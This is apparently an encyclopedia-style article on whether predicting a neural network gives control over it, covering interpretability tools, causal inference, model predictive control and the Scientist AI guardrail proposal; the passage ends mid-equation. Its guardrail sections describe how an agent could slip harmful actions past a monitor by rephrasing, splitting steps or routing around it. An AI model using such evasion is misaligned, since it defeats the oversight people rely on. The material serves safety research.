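# Whether predicting a neural network means controlling it, and whether its inner workings can be known

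## What it means to predict, control and know a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program performs some task well. Such networks recognise images, play Go and, as large language models, write text and computer code. Their makers can often predict what a network will do with a familiar kind of input, and they can print out every number inside it. But they disagree about whether this gives them control over the network and whether it amounts to knowing what the network is doing.

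Much of the argument takes place in mechanistic interpretability, the field that examines a network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats it as an open question whether understanding how models work makes them safer. The argument is difficult partly because "predict", "control" and "know" each have several senses, and a claim that is true in one sense can be false in another.

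### How a trained network computes

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 receives 4 and 1, the sum is 1 and the unit passes on 1. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −3.5 and it passes on 0. The number a unit passes on for a given input to the network is its *activation*. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

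Most current language models are *transformers*, a design that arranges these sums in a particular way. The model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own list of numbers, often several thousand long. This running list is the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the list belonging to "it" can pick up something from the list belonging to an earlier noun. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's list separately. If *h* is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

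*h*′ = *h* + Attn(*h*), and then *h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′),

and hands *h*″ to the next layer. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream at any depth is therefore the starting list plus everything that the layers up to that point have added. This is convenient for anyone who wants to take the computation apart, because a sum has separable terms. After the last layer the model turns the stream into a probability for each possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the text and begins again.

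People write the code that trains a neural network, and the training sets the weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. For a language model, the code starts from random weights, runs the network on a passage of text and compares its probabilities with the token that came next. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights amount to a working program. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The makers choose the architecture, the data and the measure of error, but not the steps by which the finished program gets from input to output.

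An ordinary program carries traces of its author's plan, such as named variables and functions with a stated purpose. A trained neural network has no such traces, because training only adjusts the network to reduce its error.

### Instruments for looking inside

Developers train chat assistants to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. If an assistant refuses the bomb request but answers a request for a cake recipe, its activations in the two cases must differ at some point. Most of the methods in dispute are ways to find such a difference or interfere with it.

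A *feature* is a property of the input or the task that the network represents internally, and "this is a request to refuse" might be one. A *direction* is a pattern of activations, treated as an arrow in the space of all possible activations. Barez and colleagues use a simple recipe for finding a refusal direction as an example. One records the residual stream at one layer for many requests that the assistant refuses and many that it answers, averages each group, and subtracts the average for answered requests from the average for refused ones. If the stream held only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for refused requests and (1, 2) for answered ones, the refusal direction would be (2, −1). To score a new request, one multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and adds the results, so a stream of (4, 0) scores 8 and one of (0, 3) scores −3.

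The direction used in this way is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations. Researchers more often find the direction by training the probe on labelled examples. They often grade probes by AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that later layers use it.

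*Steering* adds a direction to the activations while the network runs, to change the output. Adding (2, −1) to the stream (0, 3) gives (2, 2) and raises its score from −3 to 2. Subtracting exactly as much of the direction as the stream contains turns (4, 0) into (0.8, 1.6) and brings its score to zero. If the assistant then stops refusing, the direction had some influence on refusal.

*Patching* replaces activations in one run with activations from another. A researcher runs the assistant on the bomb request and saves the activations at one place, then runs it on the cake recipe and puts the saved activations in at the same place. If the assistant now refuses to help with the cake, something at that place causes refusals. Researchers can repeat this at other places to find which parts matter for the output.

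This is necessary because single units often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to humans. One proposed reason is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have units by overlapping them. A flat sheet of paper has room for only two arrows at right angles to each other, but a space of several thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number that are almost at right angles. Features stored along these directions would interfere with each other only a little. Researchers still dispute whether large language models work this way.

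A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which builds on that hypothesis, is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. A stream of 4,000 numbers might become a sum of 50 entries from a dictionary of 32,000, each with its own direction and strength. Training penalises both the gap between the original and rebuilt activations and the total strength of the active entries. The second penalty pushes the strength of most entries to zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to a single concept, with perhaps one for harmful requests.

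Features describe what the network represents at some point, but not how it got there or what it does next. To explain those steps, researchers look for a *circuit*, a set of internal parts and connections that they claim carries out one behaviour. A circuit for refusal might consist of some attention heads (the separate units of the attention part) that carry information from the word "bomb" to the end of the request, an MLP that writes the refusal direction there, and later layers that then make "I can't help" more probable. Researchers can test whether the circuit is *necessary*, meaning that removing it damages the behaviour, and whether it is *sufficient*, meaning that it still produces the behaviour when everything outside it carries activations from an unrelated run.

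### Predicting what happens, and predicting what would happen

Probes and patching are used to answer different kinds of question. Judea Pearl, whose work underlies much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, sorts questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018): association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the levels with medical questions: what a symptom reveals about a disease, whether taking aspirin will cure a headache, and whether aspirin was what stopped a past headache.

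*Passive prediction* forecasts what a system will do when left alone, and requires only P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where X is observed. *Interventional prediction* forecasts what the system will do if someone changes a given part or input. It requires P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y when someone sets X, regardless of what would otherwise have determined X.

The probability of Y when X is observed, P(Y | X), can differ greatly from the probability of Y when X is forced, P(Y | do(X)). Let X be a high score along the refusal direction and Y a refusal, and imagine two assistants that both receive harmful requests half of the time. In assistant A, a harmful request produces a high score in 95% of cases and, by a separate route, a refusal in 95% of cases. For harmless requests, both figures are 5%. P(Y | X) is about 0.9, so a high score predicts refusal well. But nothing downstream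 uses the score, so forcing it up doesn't affect refusals, and P(Y | do(X)) is 0.5, the overall refusal rate. Assistant B has the same scores, but there the score causes the refusals, and P(Y | do(X)) is also about 0.9. The rate at which it causes them is chosen so that the records of X and Y look exactly like those of assistant A, which means no number of these records alone could distinguish the two assistants.

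*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) gives the general rule that information about a higher level answers questions at the levels below it, but the reverse does not hold in general. With enough background assumptions, or records of the right additional variables, observation can sometimes show what an intervention would do. In the example, recording whether each request was harmful would help a great deal.

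Passive forecasts also depend on the mix of cases they are based on. If harmful requests fell from half of all requests to one in a hundred, P(Y | X) would drop from about 0.9 to about 0.2 in assistant A, even with the same weights, but would not change in assistant B. So once the situation changes, even a forecaster who has never intervened may need to know how the parts are connected.

Neural networks are unusually easy to intervene on. To estimate P(Y | do(X)), a doctor has to organise a trial, while a researcher with access to a network's weights can overwrite an activation and look at the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places probes at the association level of Pearl's ladder and patching at the intervention level. Counterfactual claims require more, because they concern what would have happened in a particular case, such as what an assistant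 would have done with a request it refused if one activation had been different. The standard method is to infer the background conditions of the actual case, change that one variable, and work out the consequences with those conditions held fixed. According to the paper, most claims that interpretability researchers phrase as counterfactual are really interventional.

Although intervening on a network is easy, overwriting an activation only shows what happens on the requests tested, and a developer usually wants to know about requests that nobody has typed yet. Useful interventional prediction means correctly predicting the effect of an intervention before testing it.

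### What counts as control

Here, *control* means the ability to bring about a chosen behaviour reliably and without unwanted side effects. It requires a lever X that a person can set: the wording of the prompt, the weights through further training, or the activations through steering. Some setting *x* of that lever must make P(Y = the chosen behaviour | do(X = *x*)) close to 1 across the inputs that matter, while leaving the network's other behaviours mostly unchanged. Steering that made an assistant refuse every bomb request would be reliable, but it would not count as control if the assistant also refused most requests for cake recipes.

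Under this definition, interventional prediction is not enough for control. A driver in a car without a steering wheel can predict exactly where each press of the pedal will take the car, but can only reach points on one straight line. Similarly, someone might know exactly how every available intervention affects a network and find that none produces the behaviour they want.

Control engineers have a stricter notion, *controllability*, which requires that suitable inputs can take a system from any internal state to any other in finite time. They distinguish this from the ability to drive the output to a chosen value, and neither ability guarantees the other. The same distinction applies to neural networks. A company that wants its assistant to refuse bomb-making requests is asking for a certain output, which many different internal states might produce, while a researcher who wants it to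 refuse for the right reason is also asking for something about the internal state. People who disagree about whether a network is "under control" sometimes mean these two different things without noticing.

### Four standards of knowing

Writers often call neural networks black boxes. Thomas Fel, who has studied vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, prefers to think of a network as a glass box. "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet," he says in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*. Both descriptions are fair, but by different standards of what counts as knowing a network, and at least four such standards are in use.

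The most modest sense of knowing a network is *access*, which means having every number in it. Developers already have this. Lillicrap and Kording observe that anyone with a trained network can compute and inspect any aspect of its representations, and in this sense has a complete description of it. Nobody in the debate denies this, though customers who reach a commercial model only over the internet don't have access. Access also allows exact simulation, since running the network on a request shows what the network does with it. But it doesn't provide a description that a person can take in. A network with a billion weights needs roughly a billion multiplications for each token, and a person who did one every second would need more than thirty years to finish a single token.

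*Compactness* requires a description short enough for a person to follow. Lillicrap and Kording suggested that such a description might use an intermediate language in which programmers could write a powerful Go-playing network without training it. Since no such language existed, they concluded that we best understand networks through the short code that trains them, and conjectured that the same may be true of brains. The training code is a compact description of how a network was produced, but someone who understands every line still cannot tell from it why an assistant refused a particular request.

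*Coverage* is the share of a network's computation or behaviour that an explanation accounts for. A common way to measure it is to replace some activations with the explanation's version of them and see how much of the network's performance remains. Suppose the network's error is 2 when it runs normally, 10 when those activations are deleted, and 3 when the explanation supplies them. Deleting the activations adds eight points of error, and the explanation removes seven of them, so it recovers 87.5% of the lost performance. There is a trade-off between shortness and coverage, since the full list of weights covers everything but a single easy-to-follow sentence about refusal covers little.

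*Uniqueness*, technically called *identifiability*, means that the evidence singles out one explanation and rules out its rivals. Behaviour alone cannot do this. A program that reports whether a number is even might look at the last digit or divide by two and check the remainder, and its answers would be the same either way. Interventions can rule out some explanations. Under a criterion called *causal abstraction*, a high-level description is correct if changing one of its variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the activations. Two quite different descriptions might still both meet this criterion. That would be a problem if they attributed different algorithms to the same weights, but not if they merely relabelled the same activations, for example by measuring them along rotated axes.

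A description of a neural network has *forecasting power* if it predicts the network's behaviour in new situations, whether these are inputs unlike those the researchers studied or interventions nobody has tried. It need not be the only correct description; astronomers predicted the positions of planets fairly well for centuries using models with the Earth at the centre. Nor does a person need to be able to follow it, since a second neural network might do the forecasting. Further training complicates forecasting because it can change the mechanism behind a behaviour while the behaviour itself looks the same.

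A description can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. In the refusal example, "The assistant refuses when the score along this direction passes a threshold" is very compact, but other descriptions might also fit, and this one might not predict the assistant's answer to a bomb request disguised as a poem. Since access is not in doubt, the dispute about knowledge concerns the other three standards.

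### The two questions

Suppose someone can predict a network's behaviour accurately, so that for the inputs that matter they know P(Y | X), or even P(Y | do(X)) for some of its parts. The question of control is whether this guarantees that they can find a change within their power that reliably produces the behaviour they choose, without unwanted side effects. The converse question is whether control requires prediction, in which case any limit on prediction also limits control.

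Whether a large trained network can be known depends on whether anyone can find a description of it that is compact, unique or able to predict its behaviour in new situations, and on how much of the network that description would cover. The answer may differ for each property. Prediction connects this question to control, because a description that correctly predicts the effects of untried interventions would supply the P(Y | do(X)) needed to choose an intervention.

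## The view that good enough prediction gives control

The simplest argument that prediction brings control turns a forecaster into a chooser. Suppose someone has a set of actions *A* open to them, and can forecast what will happen if they take any one of them. They score each forecast outcome by how much they want it, compare the scores, and take the action with the highest one. In symbols, they choose

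*a*\* = the *a* in *A* that maximises E[*U*(*Y*) | do(*a*)],

where *Y* is the outcome, *U*(*Y*) is its value to the chooser, and E averages over everything the forecaster is unsure about. The choosing step requires no further knowledge of the system, because a few lines of code can find the largest number in a list. All the difficulty is in the forecasts, so whoever has them also has a controller. (Cyberneticists have argued for the converse, that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates, but the selection argument doesn't depend on that.)

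The forecasts don't have to be perfect. Suppose each action's forecast value is within some margin *ε* of its true value, and the chooser picks the action with the highest forecast. That action's true value is at least its forecast minus *ε*. Its forecast is at least as high as the best action's forecast, which is at least the best action's true value minus *ε*. So the chosen action is worth at most 2*ε* less than the best one. If the forecasts are accurate to within one point on a hundred-point scale, the chosen action is at most two points worse than the best. As the error shrinks, the result approaches the best that any controller could do with the same actions.

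An engineer could try to control a neural network with different prompts, weight changes or steering directions. If they could predict how each one would affect everything the network does, they could pick one that makes the assistant refuse bomb requests but still provide cake recipes, without knowing why it works. The predictions could even come from a second network that nobody understands.

### Model predictive control

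Engineers already use prediction to control machines in a method called *model predictive control*, which has been common in oil refineries and chemical plants for decades. At each step, the controller measures the current state *x*₀ and uses a model, *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ), to predict where each possible sequence of inputs *u*₀, *u*₁, … would take the system over the next *N* steps. It finds the permitted sequence with the lowest total penalty, such as the sum of the squared distances from a target. It applies only the first input, then measures the state again and makes a new plan.

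A room is at 17°C, its target is 20°C, and it is 7°C outside. Each hour the room loses a fifth of its temperature difference from the outdoors, and a heater adds 0, 2 or 4 degrees, so there are nine possible plans for the next two hours. Full heat in both hours gives forecasts of 19 and 20.6 degrees, with squared errors of 1 and 0.36. No other plan has a smaller total squared error, so the controller turns the heater to full for one hour. If someone opens a window and the room reaches only 18 degrees, the controller plans again from 18, even though the model doesn't account for the window. The best plan is then an hour of full heat followed by an hour of half heat.

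Measuring again after every step stops forecast errors from piling up, which is why a fairly crude model can control a room's temperature well. And a mistake only leaves the room slightly cold for an hour. But if an AI agent deletes a company's only copy of its customer records, measuring again can't correct the mistake.

### Choosing what merely looks best

The 2*ε* guarantee requires small errors for every action on the list, including strange ones new to the forecaster. A maximiser picks the action with the highest forecast, which may be high because the action is good or because the forecast is wrong. A longer list gives more chances for a forecast with a large error to be the highest.

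Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, discuss a version of this problem in which the predictor forecasts what cameras will record. Even if the forecasts are perfectly accurate, someone who always picks the action whose forecast footage shows the most happy people could easily end up with people who only look happy on camera. Hubinger and colleagues thought that planning with such a predictor would probably require some access to its internal model of the world the cameras record, so they looked for a use that would be safe without that access.

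Hubinger and colleagues proposed keeping the predictor and dropping the maximising. The user supplies an observation, and the predictor works out what else someone would observe in a world that contained it. For example, the user might supply the observation that a researcher has started a project, and ask what will be on the researcher's desk a year later. To answer, the predictor has to work out what the researcher did in between. Hubinger and colleagues thought that large language models were plausibly already predictors of this kind, where the prompt is the observation and the process that collects text from the internet is the camera.

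In Pearl's terms, giving a predictor an observation is seeing, not doing, which makes the predictor hard to steer. An observation changes its estimates of whatever could have caused that observation. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. Given that a person has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a predictor may infer that they wanted to be near their family or, if it has the information that they grew up there, that there has been an earthquake. The user gets a prediction about the world the predictor rates most likely given the observation, which may not be the world they had in mind. Hubinger and colleagues worried most that a predictor would forecast the output of a malign AI system without the user knowing, so they advised asking for predictions of humans doing complex tasks in a world without AI.

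The proposal is now mainly of historical interest. It treats a language model as a pure predictor, and Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure whether that description fits a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people rate highly. Leading assistants now go through a good deal of reward-based training.

### Scientist AI and the veto

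Another way to avoid the maximiser's problem is to let one system propose actions and use a separate predictor only to stop the dangerous ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a predictor for this job called Scientist AI. Its world model generates cause-and-effect theories that explain the available data. Its other part weighs those theories and returns the probability of an answer to a question. The system keeps no memory between questions and is designed to have no goals of its own.

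As a guardrail, Scientist AI checks each action that an AI agent proposes. It generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026), which places Scientist AI inside a wider system of checks, uses the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Scientist AI might estimate the chance that the patch takes a service offline or opens a security hole, and the agent could install it only if that chance was low enough.

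This is still the selection argument, but with only two options, allowing an action or blocking it. If the action has a probability *p* of causing a harm of size *L*, allowing it has an expected loss of *pL*. If blocking a harmless action causes a loss of *B*, blocking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is therefore better whenever *p* is above *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the harm is 10,000 times as bad as a needless block, the threshold should be about 1 in 10,000.

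Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal version for the case in which the action is the release of one of the predictor's own answers. For a harmful event *H* in a context *c*, the guardrail calculates

Δ = logit *Q*(*H* | *c*, do(release)) − logit *Q*(*H* | *c*, do(withhold)),

where *Q* is the predictor's probability and logit *p* is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It counts a negative Δ as zero and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold *α*. Both terms forecast an intervention, so the rule compares what releasing the answer would cause with what withholding it would cause.

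Because the rule uses odds, it responds to relative changes in risk. If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, Δ is about 2.3. If it raises the chance from 50% to 80%, Δ is only about 1.4, although the increase in expected harm is more than thirty times as large. With *α* set at 2, the guardrail would withhold the first answer and release the second.

The rule also assumes that withholding is the safe default. That is reasonable for a system that answers questions, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could do more harm than one that finishes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such cases for separate analysis. They also point out that individually acceptable answers can add up to something harmful. Suppose 50 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1, and these increases add together. The odds of harm then rise almost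 150-fold, which would turn a risk of 1 in 10,000 into about 1.5%. To prevent this, a guardrail would need something like a limit on cumulative risk, and the 2026 paper leaves the design of that limit to future work.

This all depends on the predictor being honest, since a predictor with aims of its own could let harmful actions through. The 2026 proposal would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward or select it for what happens after someone uses its answers. The central theorem bounds the probability of training a dangerous predictor at *C* × *R*. If all possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and *C* limits how many times larger training can make that share.

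Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk. For a mental-health chatbot, they imagine 100 critical moments with each of 100 users, and suppose that 1% of predictors would make the dangerous error at any given moment. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure only for a sense of scale. The theorem rightly doesn't assume independence, because a single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise one kind of manipulation, could produce thousands of these errors together. Nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice, so the theorem establishes what would have to be true for the training to be safe, but the case that it is true remains informal. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from mistakes a predictor makes because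 it has too little data or computing power.

The system is still unfinished. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for the step that teaches the predictor to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", but it gives no finished algorithm and leaves empirical validation to future work. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA was donating computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. So far, the case for this guardrail rests on argument, with no measured error rates.

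### A million actions

Even a very accurate guardrail makes many mistakes when harm is rare. Imagine an agent that proposes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a predictor that catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The results would be:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The guardrail lets one harmful action through and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the 10,098 blocked actions are harmful. Reviewing every blocked action for five minutes would take a person about 840 hours.

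The guardrail blocks 101 harmless actions for every harmful one, so it is worth having if a harmful action is more than 101 times as bad as a needless block. A destroyed database easily meets that threshold if a needless block wastes only a few minutes. But if a single missed action could be catastrophic, catching 99% of harmful actions isn't good enough, however little trouble the false alarms cause.

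The catch rate may also fall in use. An agent trying to get a harmful action past the predictor can rephrase it or split it into steps and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. This is the maximiser's problem again, except that the agent now does the searching and finds the predictor's errors. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, so that the agent can't easily get around it.

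### What the argument assumes

The selection argument depends on predicting the effects of interventions, and records of past behaviour may not be enough for that. Suppose people at a company nearly always made a backup before deleting a database. A predictor trained on records of those deletions, but unable to see whether a backup exists, would rate deletion as fairly safe. It would be right about the recorded deletions but badly wrong about an agent that deletes a database without making a backup.

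The chooser also needs a way to act on the predictions, which for a guardrail means being able to stop the agent's action. If the agent finds a route to the internet that bypasses the guardrail, the predictor may be as accurate as before, but the guardrail can no longer stop what the agent does through that route.

A controller also needs enough time to make the forecasts. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. Model predictive control avoids this by using short horizons and models simple enough that the best plan can be calculated without trying them all. A guardrail has much less to compute because it only compares allowing one proposed action with blocking it, but it must finish before the action goes ahead.

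Finally, the forecasts must stay true once someone acts on them, which they may not if people respond to the forecast itself.

### A veto does not produce good actions

Even if all these assumptions hold, a guardrail gives only partial control. It can veto an agent's proposed actions, but the agent still decides what to propose. If an assistant writes bad cake recipes, a perfect guardrail against harm will let them all through. If an agent proposes only dangerous actions, the guardrail will block every proposal and nothing will get done.

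A developer could close this gap by asking the agent for many proposals and using the predictor to pick the best. If 1 proposal in 20 is good and the predictor can recognise good ones, 60 independent proposals will give it at least one to pick about 95% of the time. But this brings back the maximiser, which tends to pick actions whose forecasts are wrong. It also makes the predictor part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2025 proposal that a user could make Scientist AI part of an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers. They count this as misuse and propose using another copy of Scientist AI to guard against it.

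## The view that prediction can leave control untouched

The selection argument requires forecasts of what each action would cause, but many good forecasts don't include this. A meteorologist can predict tomorrow's rain without being able to cause or prevent it. Those who think prediction doesn't always give control believe that much of what researchers can forecast about neural networks is like this.

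### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two people making decisions about rain. One sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella to work. The other faces a drought and has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance. The first person needs to know only how likely rain is. If getting wet is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella, it makes sense to carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. The second person needs to know whether dancing makes rain more likely, and no forecast of rain can settle that, even one based on past dances. If villagers dance only when clouds gather, rain will often follow a dance, so a record of dances will help to forecast rain even if the dances do nothing.

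Kleinberg and colleagues express the difference in one equation. Let *X*₀ be the decision, *Y* the outcome and *π*(*X*₀, *Y*) the payoff. A small change in the decision changes the payoff by

d*π*/d*X*₀ = ∂*π*/∂*X*₀ + (∂*π*/∂*Y*)(∂*Y*/∂*X*₀).

The first term is the value of the decision in itself. For an umbrella, this depends on *Y*, because an umbrella is useful in rain and a burden in sunshine, so calculating it requires a prediction. The second term contains ∂*Y*/∂*X*₀, the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating that requires causal knowledge. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so the second term is zero and a forecast is enough to decide whether to take one. A rain dance has no value apart from any rain it brings, so the first term is zero and the decision depends on whether dancing causes rain.

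Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mostly covers older people. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon after surgery goes through the pain of the operation for little benefit. They trained a model on records of 65,395 operations to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on 32,695 others. In a simulation, they gave the operations of the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible people at lower risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million, but about 38,500 high-risk patients who would have survived the year would have to wait.

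These forecasts would save a lot of money and pain, but they wouldn't extend anyone's life. They also give little guidance on how to do so, because a model tuned to forecast deaths can put a large weight on something that merely accompanies poor health. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that such weights come with few useful guarantees.

Treating a decision as an umbrella problem means making the causal assumption that ∂*Y*/∂*X*₀ is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month partly because the surgery might have caused some of them. If the assumption is wrong, an accurate forecast can do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* makes this argument about models that predict medical outcomes. Suppose that 70 of every 100 patients with a certain tumour die with treatment and 90 die without it. A model trained on treated patients flags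 all 100 as likely to die, so their doctors decide that treatment is futile and stop giving it. Without treatment, 20 more patients die, which raises the forecast's accuracy from 70% to 90%.

### Causes as handles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes theories that treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". Low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so a falling needle is a good sign of a storm. But turning the needle by hand doesn't bring a storm, so the needle is not a cause of storms. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | needle low) is high, while P(storm | do(needle low)) is no higher than the usual chance of a storm.

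This test works only if the hand moves the needle and disturbs nothing else that matters. The philosopher James Woodward set out what an intervention on *X* must be like to show whether *X* causes *Y*:

- The intervention alone fixes *X*, overriding whatever normally sets it.
- It doesn't affect *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*. Giving patients a pill breaks this condition if the act of taking it makes them feel better and the drug inside does nothing.
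- Nothing that causes the intervention also affects *Y* by another route. Someone who checks the air pressure before setting the needle will find that storms still follow low settings.
- It leaves the other causes of *Y* as they were, except for any that lie on the path from *X* to *Y*.

A causal claim can be true even if nobody can intervene on the cause. The moon's gravity causes the tides, and tide tables forecast them well, but nobody can move the moon. A person can therefore predict an outcome accurately and know what causes it without being able to control it.

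### A network with a copied unit

The same gap can appear inside a neural network, even when a researcher can see every number in it. Take a network with one input *x* and two hidden units, *u* and *v*. Both units copy the input, and the output *y* depends only on *v*:

*u* = *x*, *v* = *x*, *y* = 0·*u* + 1·*v* = *v*.

A researcher puts a probe on *u* and finds that it predicts the output perfectly. If *x* is 2, then *u* and *y* are both 2, and *u* and *y* match exactly for every other input too. The researcher then tries to change the output by setting *u* to 5.

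In Pearl's account, do(*u* = 5) means replacing the equation for *u* with *u* = 5 and leaving the other equations unchanged. The equations for *v* and *y* don't mention *u*, so the output stays at 2. The table shows this run beside three others.

| Run with *x* = 2 | *u* | *v* | Probe on *u* | Output *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set *u* to 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Set *v* to 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
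| Add 3 × (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The probe's direction is (1, 0), because its score is 1·*u* + 0·*v*. The direction that moves the output most for its length is (0, 1). The *cosine* of two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To calculate it, one multiplies the matching numbers, adds the products and divides by the product of the two lengths. Here the cosine is (1×0 + 0×1)/(1×1) = 0, so a direction that predicts the output perfectly can be at right angles to the one that moves it most.

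But (1, 0) is not the only perfect probe. The direction (1, 1) gives the score *u* + *v*, which is always twice the output, and adding it also moves the output, as the last row of the table shows. Its cosine with (0, 1) is about 0.71. In general, a direction (*a*, *b*) gives the score (*a* + *b*)*x*, which reveals the output unless *a* + *b* is zero, and adding the direction changes the output by *b*. There are therefore infinitely many perfect probes, including (0, 1). The direction (1, −1) has the opposite defect to (1, 0), because its score is zero on every ordinary run, yet adding it lowers the output by 1. So whether adding a perfect probe's direction changes this network's output depends on which perfect probe the researcher happened to choose.

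The researcher can't make that choice from ordinary runs, because *u* and *v* are equal in all of them. In a network this small, the researcher could look at the output weights, 0 and 1, or try one intervention. In a large model, the effect of a direction passes through many later layers, so the weights are much harder to interpret this way.

Training a probe to detect something favours less noisy signals, whether or not the output depends on them. Let *x* be 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and give the copies *u* and *v* independent noise with variances 0.01 and 1. The averages for the two groups differ by (2, 2). The best linear detector of harmful requests weights each unit by its difference divided by its variance, which gives (2/0.01, 2/1) = (200, 2). This points almost entirely along *u*, because *u* is less noisy. A step of length 1 along the difference in averages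 moves the output by 0.71, but a step of the same length along the best detector moves it by only 0.01.

Large models show a similar gap. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference in averages than the best probes were. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that probes steer much better when researchers restrict them to directions with large downstream effects.

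The difference in averages has a different weakness, because it includes every unit whose average differs between the groups, even those that don't affect the output. Steering with (1, 1) works here, but that doesn't show that *u* affects the output. By Woodward's conditions, adding (1, 1) is not a proper intervention on *u*, because it also changes *v*. If some other behaviour depended on *u*, adding (1, 1) would change that behaviour too, which could be a side effect that control rules out.

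### When a regularity becomes a lever

The unit *u* never influenced the output. The British economist Charles Goodhart described a different kind of failure, in which a dependable regularity breaks down because people start to use it. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for something that moved with it but was easier to manage. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart remarked that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999) points out in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected, rather than spurious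 correlations.

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The oil shock and a boom in house prices upset economies in the same years, so some breakdown was likely anyway. The banks' way of choosing measures may also have contributed, because a measure with the best record has usually had some luck, and luck tends not to last. But if luck were the whole explanation, the chosen measures should have become about as unreliable as the rest, and Goodhart recalls that they seemed to break down worst.

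The economist Robert Lucas gave a theoretical explanation in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He accepted that the large economic models of the time made good short-term forecasts, and thought that these would probably get better. He nevertheless argued that simulations with the same models could give no useful information about what a new policy would do. Such a model predicts the next state of the economy from the present one:

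*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ),

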